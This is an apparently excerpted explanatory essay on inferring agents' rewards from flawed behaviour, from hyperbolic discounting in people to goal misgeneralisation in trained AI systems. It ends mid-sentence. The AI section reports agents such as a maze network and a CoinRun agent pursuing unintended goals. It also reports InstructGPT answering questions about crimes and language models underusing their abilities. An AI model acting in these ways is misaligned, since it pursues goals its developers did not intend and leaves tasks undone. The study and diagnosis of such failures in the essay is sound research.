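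Evans and colleagues explain both walks by hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of an outcome $d$ steps away by $1+kd$, where $k$ sets how strongly they discount. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 on day 30. An ordinary discount factor never causes this reversal, because the passing of time changes both values in the same proportion.

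The value of an action $a$ that lies $d$ steps ahead is

$$EU_{s,d}(a)=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+E\big[EU_{s',d+1}(a')\big]$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent expects to take there. Naive and sophisticated agents both choose soft-optimally. A naive agent expects its future self to weigh outcomes as it does now, while a sophisticated agent knows that its future self will measure delays from that later time and may choose differently.

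Suppose $k$ is 1. A doughnut gives Alice a reward of 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, when she feels sick. Lunch at the café gives her 5. From her starting point, the café is eight steps away, the second doughnut shop is six, and the first is four in another direction. At the start, the café is worth 5/9 = 0.56 and the first doughnut shop 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the second doughnut shop, the café is three steps away and worth 5/4 = 1.25, but the doughnut is worth 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67. She goes in, although her reward function has not changed.

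Beth has the same reward function but foresees the temptation. She knows the direct route would end at the second doughnut shop, which is worth only 10/7 − 10/8 = 0.18 from the start. A ten-step route to the café that avoids this shop is worth 5/11 = 0.45, so she takes it.

### How people explained the walks

Evans and colleagues invented the walkers, then tested whether people's explanations of the walks matched their model's. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. A wish for variety, a liking for long walks and a plain preference for doughnuts were rated lower.

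In the second experiment, people saw no earlier walks, and the walker might have false beliefs. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. This time they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For instance, they suggested that Alice may not have known the first doughnut shop was open, or may have liked the second one better, and that Beth may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

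For each walk, the three explanations that scored highest with people also scored highest in the model. The model ranks temptation below the others because temptation explains a walk only for a narrow range of values. With the numbers used for Alice, she makes her walk only if the café is worth between 3 and 6.7.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, reaching it by the roundabout route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, because the detour looked like an effort to avoid temptation, and 54 per cent of the participants thought so too. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95 per cent margin for 50 single answers would be about 14, so we can't tell whether most people would agree. Still, if people assumed that others prefer what they choose most often, far fewer would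 have picked the café.

These experiments show that people readily explain odd behaviour by temptation or ignorance, but they do not show that these explanations are correct. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard. "Giving in to temptation" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that Alice pursues her goal imperfectly or that what she wants has changed.

### A taste for doughnuts near the doughnut shop

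An observer who fits local rewards will infer that what Alice wants has changed. If the observer divides the town into regions, the inferred reward will favour doughnuts in the streets around the second doughnut shop and the café elsewhere. Fitting the switching model that Nguyen and colleagues applied to taxi drivers would give a café reward that changes to a doughnut reward when a doughnut shop is close. Both descriptions fit her walk and would predict the same walk tomorrow.

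Adding an equal delay to both options tests the two accounts, because their predictions then differ. Suppose customers now have to wait two steps at both the café and the doughnut shop. When Alice is next to the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 and the café 5/6 = 0.83, so she walks on. With a fixed local taste for doughnuts and an ordinary discount factor, the wait multiplies both values by the same number, so she still goes in.

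Beth's detour is a problem for the switching model because the model's agents don't foresee a switch. The observer must either treat the detour as an error or add another reward, such as a liking for long walks. To test whether Beth likes long walks, the experimenter could close the second doughnut shop and tell her. She will then take the short route if she was avoiding temptation, or keep taking the long one if she enjoys the walk.

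A model in which people foresee their own changes of goal would also explain the detour. Beth might know that she will want something different once she smells the doughnuts. Her detour is evidence of foresight, but it doesn't show whether she is guarding against a bias or a change of goal.

### Plans that stop short

Some people go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that can examine only a limited number of possible situations while searching for a plan. The limit is random, with an average of 38 under the paper's main settings. When the agent reaches it, the agent follows its partial plan to a promising place and plans again from there. The observer's program considers many combinations of goal and partial plan, and gives more weight to those that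 match the agent's actions.

One test used a maze with locked doors, keys and three gems. Each key opens only one door. In one journey, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer. It then gets stuck because it didn't collect two other keys first. In another journey, the agent has to turn back for a key.

Eight people watched ten journeys, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged at regular intervals which gem the agent wanted. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that assumes soft-optimal actions. In the journey where the agent turned back, the standard method continued to favour the yellow gem, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly ordinary error. The people and the program shifted towards the blue gem, which was the right one.

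A switching model could easily split this journey at the turn, with the yellow gem as the first goal and the blue gem as the second, even though the agent's goal never changed. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume a fixed goal, so their program couldn't have detected a change.

They also tested the program on plans made by five people, with 30 plans from each. Three-quarters of the way through a plan, the program's first choice of goal was correct for 79 per cent of the maze journeys and 73 per cent of the plans in a block-stacking puzzle with five possible words. This is better evidence than the match with human judgements, because it compares the program's answers with the goals people were pursuing. On simulated maze journeys, though, a version of the standard method that had seen the journeys in advance named the correct gem 80 per cent of the time at the same stage, against 74 per cent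 for the new program.

### Inferring how much someone thinks

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) treat the amount of thinking an agent does as a quantity to infer. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when it can easily find the way to both. In a second maze, the orange star is just as close but the route to it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. An observer who can explain this only by a change in reward has to conclude that the agent likes orange stars less in the second maze. The soft-optimal formula doesn't help, because each route has the same true value in both mazes.

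In their model, members of a group $i$ share a reward $R$ and have budgets $\beta$ that vary from one decision to the next:

$$P(a|s)=\sum_{\beta}p(\beta|i)\,\pi(a|s;R,\beta)$$

Here $\pi(a|s;R,\beta)$ is the probability of an action after a search of length $\beta$. The sum takes little computation when a long search passes through all the shorter ones, because a single run then gives the agent's choice for every length.

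On simulated mazes, this model predicted 44 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a soft-optimal model. The simulated agents followed the researchers' own model, so the test shows only that the method can recover budgets when its assumptions hold.

Chess is a better test because we know the main goal is to win, and human play is far from optimal. Jacob and colleagues first used about 6 million moves to train a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They then used about 75,000 moves, along with the players' ratings and time limits, to infer search budgets. Their simulated player examines possible continuations one position at a time, and the budget is the number of positions it examines.

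| Model of the player | Moves predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation, without search | 42.06 |
| Search with a fixed budget of 100 | 43.64 |
| Search with a different exploration setting for each rating group | 43.77 |
| Search with a different budget for each rating group | 44.17 |

The model with inferred budgets is only about half a percentage point better than the one with a fixed budget, so the scores alone are weak evidence about how people think. The inferred budgets are more informative, and they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. The time limit is the most useful of these, because it affects how much a player can think but does not change the rules for winning. The opponent's rating is harder to interpret, since strong players tend to face strong opponents.

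If a chess player finds a better move in the same position when given more time, that is evidence against the idea that players have different goals in fast and slow games. Without such evidence, an observer who knew nothing about chess might fit different rewards to the two kinds of game and conclude that people in fast games care more about taking pawns and less about winning. Giving players more time is an imperfect test, because players in very fast games also try to run down the opponent's clock, which can make a simple move the right one.

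### One reward with changing foresight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the amount of planning vary from moment to moment. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Their program learns a single reward and a separate policy for each of several planning depths (2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the road crossing). It then learns which mixture of these policies best predicts people's actions in each state.

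The program's top prediction matched 64.7 per cent of pedestrians' actions and 71.8 per cent of drivers' actions on held-out road layouts and traffic scenarios, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method with one reward and an unlimited horizon. Measures based on the inferred depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity.

These results fit the idea of one goal pursued with varying foresight, but the larger model is also more flexible, because it can use a different mixture of policies in every state and learns these mixtures directly from people's actions. A model that could switch between rewards as freely might improve the predictions as much. Kim and colleagues hold the reward fixed and vary the planning, while Sheng and colleagues, whose model divided the mouse recordings into three goals, hold the planner fixed and vary the reward. Neither improvement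 rules out the other explanation.

### When people report their goals

Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, designed a game in which people change goals, but all the goals serve the same final reward. Players collect cat, hat and car tokens. Seven tokens of one kind make a complete suit worth 10 points, and incomplete suits earn nothing. In each round, a player chooses a card for one suit, which may produce a token. One suit's card is more likely to produce a token than the others, and the favoured suit changes every 30 rounds. Players keep their tokens when they switch, and they regularly report which suit they are pursuing.

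Suppose a player has four hats and no cats, and the chance of a token is 0.2 for hats and 0.8 for cats. If these chances stay the same, collecting three more hats to finish the set will take 3/0.2 = 15 rounds on average, and collecting seven cats will take 7/0.8 = 8.75, so the player should switch. With six hats, the last one will take only five rounds on average, so staying is better.

In the first two experiments, whose statistics imply 44 and 50 participants, people preferred the suit with the most progress to the one with the best chance of new tokens. They chose the suit with the best chance less often than a simulated player that pursued whichever suit it expected to finish soonest. The researchers attribute this to momentum, meaning that recent progress makes a goal seem more valuable. Their momentum model predicted people's choices better than the alternatives they tried. *Goal commitment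 is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* also reports that people playing a game about filling nets with seafood stick to a chosen goal more than an optimal model does.

These games show that the same person can both change goals and pursue them imperfectly. A switching model applied to the card choices could correctly identify hats and cats as successive goals. But it would represent a player's reluctance to switch as a low switching probability, without showing that the reluctance loses the player points. The experimenters set the points, so they can tell that players persist for too long, whereas nobody has such a list of points for a person's private goals.

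Learning makes it even harder to tell changed goals from flawed pursuit of one goal. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers games in which people repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Their contributions might change through Q-learning, as they update estimates of how much each choice pays, or because they switch between hidden intentions, such as cooperating and looking after themselves. A player who contributes less each round may have lost interest in cooperating, or may have wanted money throughout and learned that contributing less earns more.

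### Learning the flaw from data

If we don't know which biases a person has, we might try to learn the whole planner from examples. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward function into behaviour. They could then search for the reward function that made the network reproduce a demonstrator's choices.

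An observer can't separate a person's planner from their reward using behaviour alone, so both versions of the method assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumes that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks and can learn the planner there. The other also assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns from a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts to the person.

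The researchers tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. The demonstrators included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners that were too confident or too cautious. Each score was the true reward that planning well with the inferred reward would earn, as a percentage of the maximum. On average, the version with known rewards scored 89.5 and the version that started near optimality scored 86.4. A network trained to model the demonstrator as optimal scored 67.0, and one trained to model it as soft-optimal scored 79.7.

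However, the network introduced its own errors. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1, while the learned planners scored between 86 and 89. The exact calculation also did well with most biased demonstrators that made no random errors, but very badly with some noisy ones, so the best method depends on the demonstrator.

Better predictions of behaviour don't always mean a better inferred reward. When the network didn't start near optimality, its accuracy in predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions on new maps rose from 63.6 to 72.4 per cent. But the reward it inferred was nearly useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted, since planning with it earned only 2.6 per cent of the available reward.

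Shah and colleagues used no human data, but their version with known rewards suggests a design for experiments with people. Researchers could first pay participants to pursue known goals and learn how each person plans, then let them pursue goals of their own. This design's weakness is that it assumes people plan the same way in both parts. Someone who resists temptation when collecting tokens may give in when passing a doughnut shop.

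### When a flaw reveals the reward

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make a person's reward easier to infer if the observer models the bias correctly. In their example, a rational driver merges between two cars whether or not he wants to drive fast. A short-sighted driver merges if he doesn't care much about speed, but starts to overtake if he does. An observer can therefore infer the preference only from the short-sighted driver's behaviour.

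They simulated this in a merging task with four possible rewards. The table shows how much the driver's behaviour reduced the observer's uncertainty. For an observer who initially considered the four rewards equally likely, the largest possible reduction was $\ln 4 = 1.386$.

| Driver's planning horizon | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 |

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bias or noise in 20 small random worlds. With enough data, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did.

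Alice's walk shows why this can happen. If we know her discounting and her rewards for doughnuts, we can infer from her change of course that the café is worth between 3 and 6.7 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the first doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second. If she had gone straight to the café, we would have learned only a lower limit. An observer who fits a separate reward near the second doughnut shop also loses the upper limit, because they no longer treat her turn as a choice made under the same reward.

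When Chan and colleagues modelled biased agents as soft-optimal, the inferred rewards could be worse than a guess made without any observations. A rough model of the bias was often good enough if it was the right type. They tested only simulated agents because, as they point out, nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

An experimenter can look for situations in which the explanations predict different choices. In Alice's case, three changes would be useful.

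| Change | Reward tied to the place | Reward that switches on the way | Hyperbolic discounting | Limited search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reaches the same corner by another route | Same choice | Depends on her goal when she arrives | Same choice | May differ if she is following an earlier plan |
| Both shops add the same wait | Same preference | Same preference unless the wait triggers a switch | Preference can reverse | Same preference if she has considered both |
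| She gets more time to think | Same choice | Same choice unless time triggers a switch | Same choice | Often a better choice |

The experimenter should make these changes on randomly chosen days and leave everything else the same. For example, if the longer wait also makes the doughnuts go cold, a change in Alice's choice is weak evidence of how she discounts time.

Stated regret could also help, though less than it may seem. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict every cigarette without identifying what this person values. But regret is also consistent with a change of goal, if the smoker's goal is a cigarette in the evening and health again the next morning.

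It would be better to ask the same person several times. If Alice says beforehand that she wants the café, and says the same while turning towards the doughnut shop, she is probably acting out of habit or by mistake. If she says at the shop that she now wants a doughnut, either temptation or a new goal could explain her choice, and the test with equal waits becomes more useful. The questions may influence her, so some participants should make the same walk without being asked anything. Players in Aenugu and O'Doherty's experiment reported their goals while choosing cards, so researchers can check such statements against behaviour.

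## Tests on trained AI systems

Unlike with a mouse or a person, researchers know the reward function of a trained AI system, because they wrote it. They can also inspect the system's internal signals, change them and watch how its behaviour responds. One group used both advantages to study a neural network that seemed to have two goals.

### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a virtual mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and reaching it earned the network a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

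The researchers looked at 5,239 mazes that contained a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Someone who always guessed that the network would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances improved on this guess:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
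- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The shorter each of these was, the more likely the network was to go for the cheese. A simple statistical model using all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes, which removes more than a third of the errors. Leaving out the distance between cheese and corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

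This looks very much like a pair of locally consistent rewards. When the cheese is close, the network behaves as if only the cheese mattered, and otherwise as if only the corner did. The regions here are sets of states, where a state includes the maze layout and the position of the cheese. The network chooses each move from the current picture alone, so it can't carry a hidden goal from one step to the next, and its active reward, if it has one, must depend on the state. The network therefore fits the original question better than the taxi drivers or the mice, whose goals might depend on what happened earlier.

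### One reward with two prizes

Within a single maze, one reward function is enough to explain the mouse's behaviour. These mazes have no loops, so they lack the small square loops that produced testable conditions in the city grid. If we ignore the steps on which the mouse stays put, some state-only reward exactly fits any soft-optimal behaviour in such a maze. Evidence for two goals therefore has to come from comparing mazes and from requiring the reward to depend on features such as cheese and corners instead of individual cells.

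Even then, a single reward function can reward reaching either the cheese or the corner, so the mouse's choice can depend on distance while its reward function stays the same. Suppose the reward is 10 for the cheese and 5 for the corner, and the discount factor is 0.9. At a decision square ten steps from the corner, the discounted value of the corner is 5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.7. Cheese five steps away has a discounted value of 5.9, so the mouse goes to the cheese. Cheese twenty steps away has a discounted value of only 1.2, so the mouse goes to the corner.

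Two of the findings count against this explanation. A mouse that weighed the two prizes in this way should find the corner less attractive when it is farther away. But neither the number of steps from the decision square to the corner nor the straight-line distance predicted the choice better than always guessing "cheese". The researchers tried each distance on its own in this test, so they could have missed a small effect. The straight-line distance to the cheese also shouldn't matter once we know the number of steps, because the walls determine how long the walk takes. Mini and colleagues found that it still helped to predict the choice, and concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

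A network with one fixed reward could also behave this way if it judged distances partly by sight and ignored some of the walls. Although the experimenters know every reward the network ever received, they cannot tell from its behaviour whether its goal changes or its planning is flawed.

### Editing the network

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. The grid corresponds roughly to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 with high activations at the location of the cheese. To check whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. The network's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the different maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in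 the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

The researchers then set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value. The network often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

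In another test, the researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't push the network away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

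The edits show that the network's responses to the cheese and to the corner are at least partly separate. However, a planner with a single reward function covering both would also need to track where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and the researchers suspect that it stops the network from detecting cheese at that location. The network would then ignore the cheese, however highly it valued it. This would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network could already detect the cheese. If the vector controlled how highly the network valued cheese, adding it might be expected to strengthen the pursuit.

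An edit would be better evidence of a change in goal if it made the network ignore the cheese while the 11 channels still marked the cheese's correct location.

### What a training reward leaves open

The maze network came from earlier experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

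One of their agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

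On the training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level make the same behaviour optimal. Both therefore belong to the feasible reward set and are locally consistent with what the agent does in the part of the state space that training covered. The programmer specified the coin reward, but the agent's behaviour on those levels supports the other equally well.

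A high score on a known training reward proves that the agent's behaviour is close to optimal for that reward in situations like those in training. This rules out any goal that would have led to a much lower score there. It also gives researchers a list of candidate goals to test, since the agent may have learned to pursue anything that regularly accompanied the reward. It doesn't prove which of these the agent pursues, or that the agent will pursue the same one everywhere.

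Nor does it prove that the agent has a goal at all, because training can also produce a set of habits. Langosco and colleagues address this in their formal definition by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first averages over reward functions $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed policies $d$ that it might be following without any goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. The definition counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and the first explanation makes its trajectories more probable on average than the second does.

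Whether an observer attributes a goal to the CoinRun agent depends on the observer's priors. An observer who considers short rules likely could explain most of the agent's behaviour with "run right and jump over whatever is in the way", without mentioning a goal. The turning habits of the mice in the labyrinth raised the same difficulty.

The system as a whole may also not have a single goal. These agents have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the intended goal, so an observer who inferred the goal from the critic's predictions could mispredict the actor's moves.

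Even a language model's developers may not know whether a fault lies in the reward or in how the model generalised from it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a conjecture about InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT gave competent answers to questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The training reward may have favoured such answers by mistake. Or the reward may have been adequate in training, and the model learned to be helpful in general, without the intended exceptions. These explanations call for different remedies, and we can't determine from a transcript of a bad answer which is right.

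### Recovering a language model's reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to infer a language model's training reward from the text it produces. They used two Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. These are tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to modern systems.

The researchers began with a reward that scores text higher the less toxic it is, and trained both models on it. They then treated the trained models as experts. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic continuation from the trained model with a toxic one from the model before this training. They fitted a reward of the form

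$$\hat R(o)=w^{\top}h(o)+b$$

where $o$ is the text and $h(o)$ is a list of numbers with which the language model represents it internally. The program adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the non-toxic text in each pair gets the higher score.

To test the inferred rewards, the researchers used them to sort sentences into toxic and non-toxic. The reward from the smaller model classified 84.2 per cent of them correctly, and the reward from the larger model classified 88.5 per cent correctly. They also trained new copies of the models on the inferred rewards. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

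| Model | Before training (%) | Original reward (%) | Inferred reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.3 |

The inferred reward worked about as well as the original, but the second row makes it unclear what the method measures. Training barely changed the larger model's output, so that output can contain little information about the training reward, yet the inferred reward was more accurate for this model. The accuracy may come from the pairs, since the method as described pairs non-toxic text with toxic text. A program could learn to recognise toxic text from such pairs regardless of the language model's objective.

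There is some evidence that the trained model's output does matter. When the original training had gone badly, the reward inferred from the smaller model was right only about half the time. A useful control would take both halves of each pair from the untrained model. If the inferred reward were still about 88 per cent accurate, we would learn little from the method about the trained model's goal.

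The program also found many rewards that worked about equally well. It produced a new one in each of 60 rounds of fitting. Of eight good rewards from the smaller model, some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly gave high scores to non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because it gives people a range of interpretations to choose from. But rewards that match on toxic and non-toxic sentences could still differ on something else, such as an empty answer, and then it would matter which one the model was pursuing.

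This method fits one reward to all prompts, so it can't show whether a model has different goals in different contexts. Suppose a model avoids insults in conversation but uses them freely in fiction. A single reward would average over the two. Researchers could instead fit one reward to conversations and another to fiction, then test each on new prompts of both kinds. If each reward predicted the model's choices well only in its own context, that would be evidence of local rewards. Researchers would still have to rule out a single reward that depends on the type of text.

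### How well does one goal explain a system?

Before fitting several rewards, an observer can measure how much of a system's behaviour one reward explains. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this by comparing a soft-optimal agent with one that acts at random. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$ (a reward function, in the terms used so far), their measure in a Markov decision process is

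$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\,E_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)-\log\frac1k\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy for $U$, $k$ is the number of available actions, and $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise level $\sigma$. The measure is zero if $U$ predicts the agent's actions no better than chance, and doubling all the rewards does not change it.

In the researchers' example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on either side with equal probability. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The score is then

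$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln0.5=0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always goes away from it both score $\ln2=0.69$, the maximum for one choice between two options. The second mouse scores this high because the measure allows $\beta$ to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that gives such a mouse a negative score.

A system with two local goals can score badly on both. Suppose the cheese and the corner always lie in opposite directions, and the mouse goes to the cheese in the half of the mazes where the cheese is near and to the corner in the other half. Over all mazes, it moves towards each half the time, so the reward for cheese and the reward for the corner both score zero. If we score the two halves separately, the reward for cheese scores 0.69 in the mazes with nearby cheese, and the reward for the corner scores 0.69 in the others.

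MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. They scored each policy twice, first with the reward built into the environment and then with the best reward a program could find. Each score is a total over many moves, so it can be much higher than 0.69.

| Policy | Environment's reward | Best reward found |
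|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random action 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random action 50% of the time | 0.2 | 2.9 |

In the first row, the program could have chosen a reward very close to the environment's, but its search missed it. In the second row, the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its moves better than the reward for all four.

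The third row shows how inferring goals from imperfect behaviour can go wrong. The agent follows the policy for the environment's reward except for occasional random actions, but that reward scores only 2.4. This is probably because a soft-optimal agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, and a random step beside a cliff can be such a mistake. A different reward scores more than ten times as high, so an observer who trusted the score would mistake the agent's random errors for evidence of a different goal.

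The score also depends on which variables the observer lets the reward use. If the reward can depend directly on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. The score can also change when the system is put in new situations, as the CoinRun agent's score would if the observer measured it against the reward for coins.

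### Language models that do less than they can

A language model may miss its goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

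Researchers estimated a model's abilities by testing it on each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. Suppose random choices gave towers of 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring ability would allow 18 cm. If the model achieved 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of the possible 3 cm over random choice.

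The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for describing current systems.

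Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps within one conversation, so longer conversations weren't the main cause. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't eliminate the difference.

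A single reward with a small penalty for every action might explain the models' behaviour in both tasks. Another measurement directly improves the answer in the measuring task, but in the tower task it helps only if it changes which blocks the model chooses. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which would create such a penalty. An observer who fitted a separate reward to each task would instead infer a reward that gives more weight to accuracy when measuring is the whole task.

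They also report that it made little difference which larger task the measurements were for. This counts slightly against a model that weighs penalties and benefits, because the value of an accurate measurement should vary between tasks. A better test would vary how much the model loses by choosing the wrong block. A model with a fixed penalty per action should measure more when that loss is larger, while one that hurries through first steps should not.

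Behavioural tests like these don't measure what a model represents internally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines them with probes, which are simple programs that try to read information about the goal from the agent's activations before and after it reasons. The agent's behaviour changed with the difficulty of the task and with irrelevant cues that resembled goals, but it was robust to changes in the environment that left the difficulty the same.

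An irrelevant cue that attracts an agent could easily be mistaken for a local goal, since a reward for approaching the cue would fit the agent's behaviour nearby. If a probe could still read the assigned goal from the activations as the agent approached the cue, distraction would be a more plausible explanation. But the agent might not be using the information the probe finds. To check, researchers would have to edit those activations and see whether the agent changed course, as they did with the cheese.

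## Conceptual argument: using local rewards to predict or serve an agent

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties and find a good set of local rewards for an agent, along with a rule for when one replaces another. They could use the rewards and the rule to predict what the agent will do, to build a machine that behaves the same way, or to act on the agent's behalf. Acting on its behalf requires much more information than the other two.

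### Predicting, imitating and helping

To predict what an agent will do, an observer needs to know which reward is active, how the agent acts under it and when the agent switches to another. The reward doesn't have to be a real goal for this to work. If a taxi driver turns off a slip road every day out of habit, a model that treats the turn as a goal will correctly predict tomorrow's turn, though it may fail if the road layout changes.

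A good predictor may not contain anything like a goal. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) points out that human values appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Training a system only to predict people will push it towards lower-level descriptions, which may contain nothing that corresponds to what a person wants.

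A machine that imitates the agent needs the same information as one that predicts it, and it will reproduce the agent's mistakes too. In *Goal completion*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a machine that learns to fly a rocket by watching human pilots. A reader asked what would happen if the pilots spent ten turns on a paper checklist before setting off. The machine could do the checks in one turn, but if it copied the pilots it would wait all ten. A reply conceded that a machine that mistakes some biases for values would waste a lot of effort, but suggested that the outcome might not be terrible.

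Someone acting on the agent's behalf has to decide whether the wait serves any purpose. They also have to choose between things the agent values under different local rewards, and local data don't show how these compare.

### Separate units and separate zeros

A woman's firm sends her to the city on some Saturdays and to the coast on others. She has a free afternoon in each place and goes home in the evening. In the city she always chooses a gallery over the cinema, and at the coast she always swims instead of walking on the cliffs. If she is exactly optimal, every row of this table fits her behaviour.

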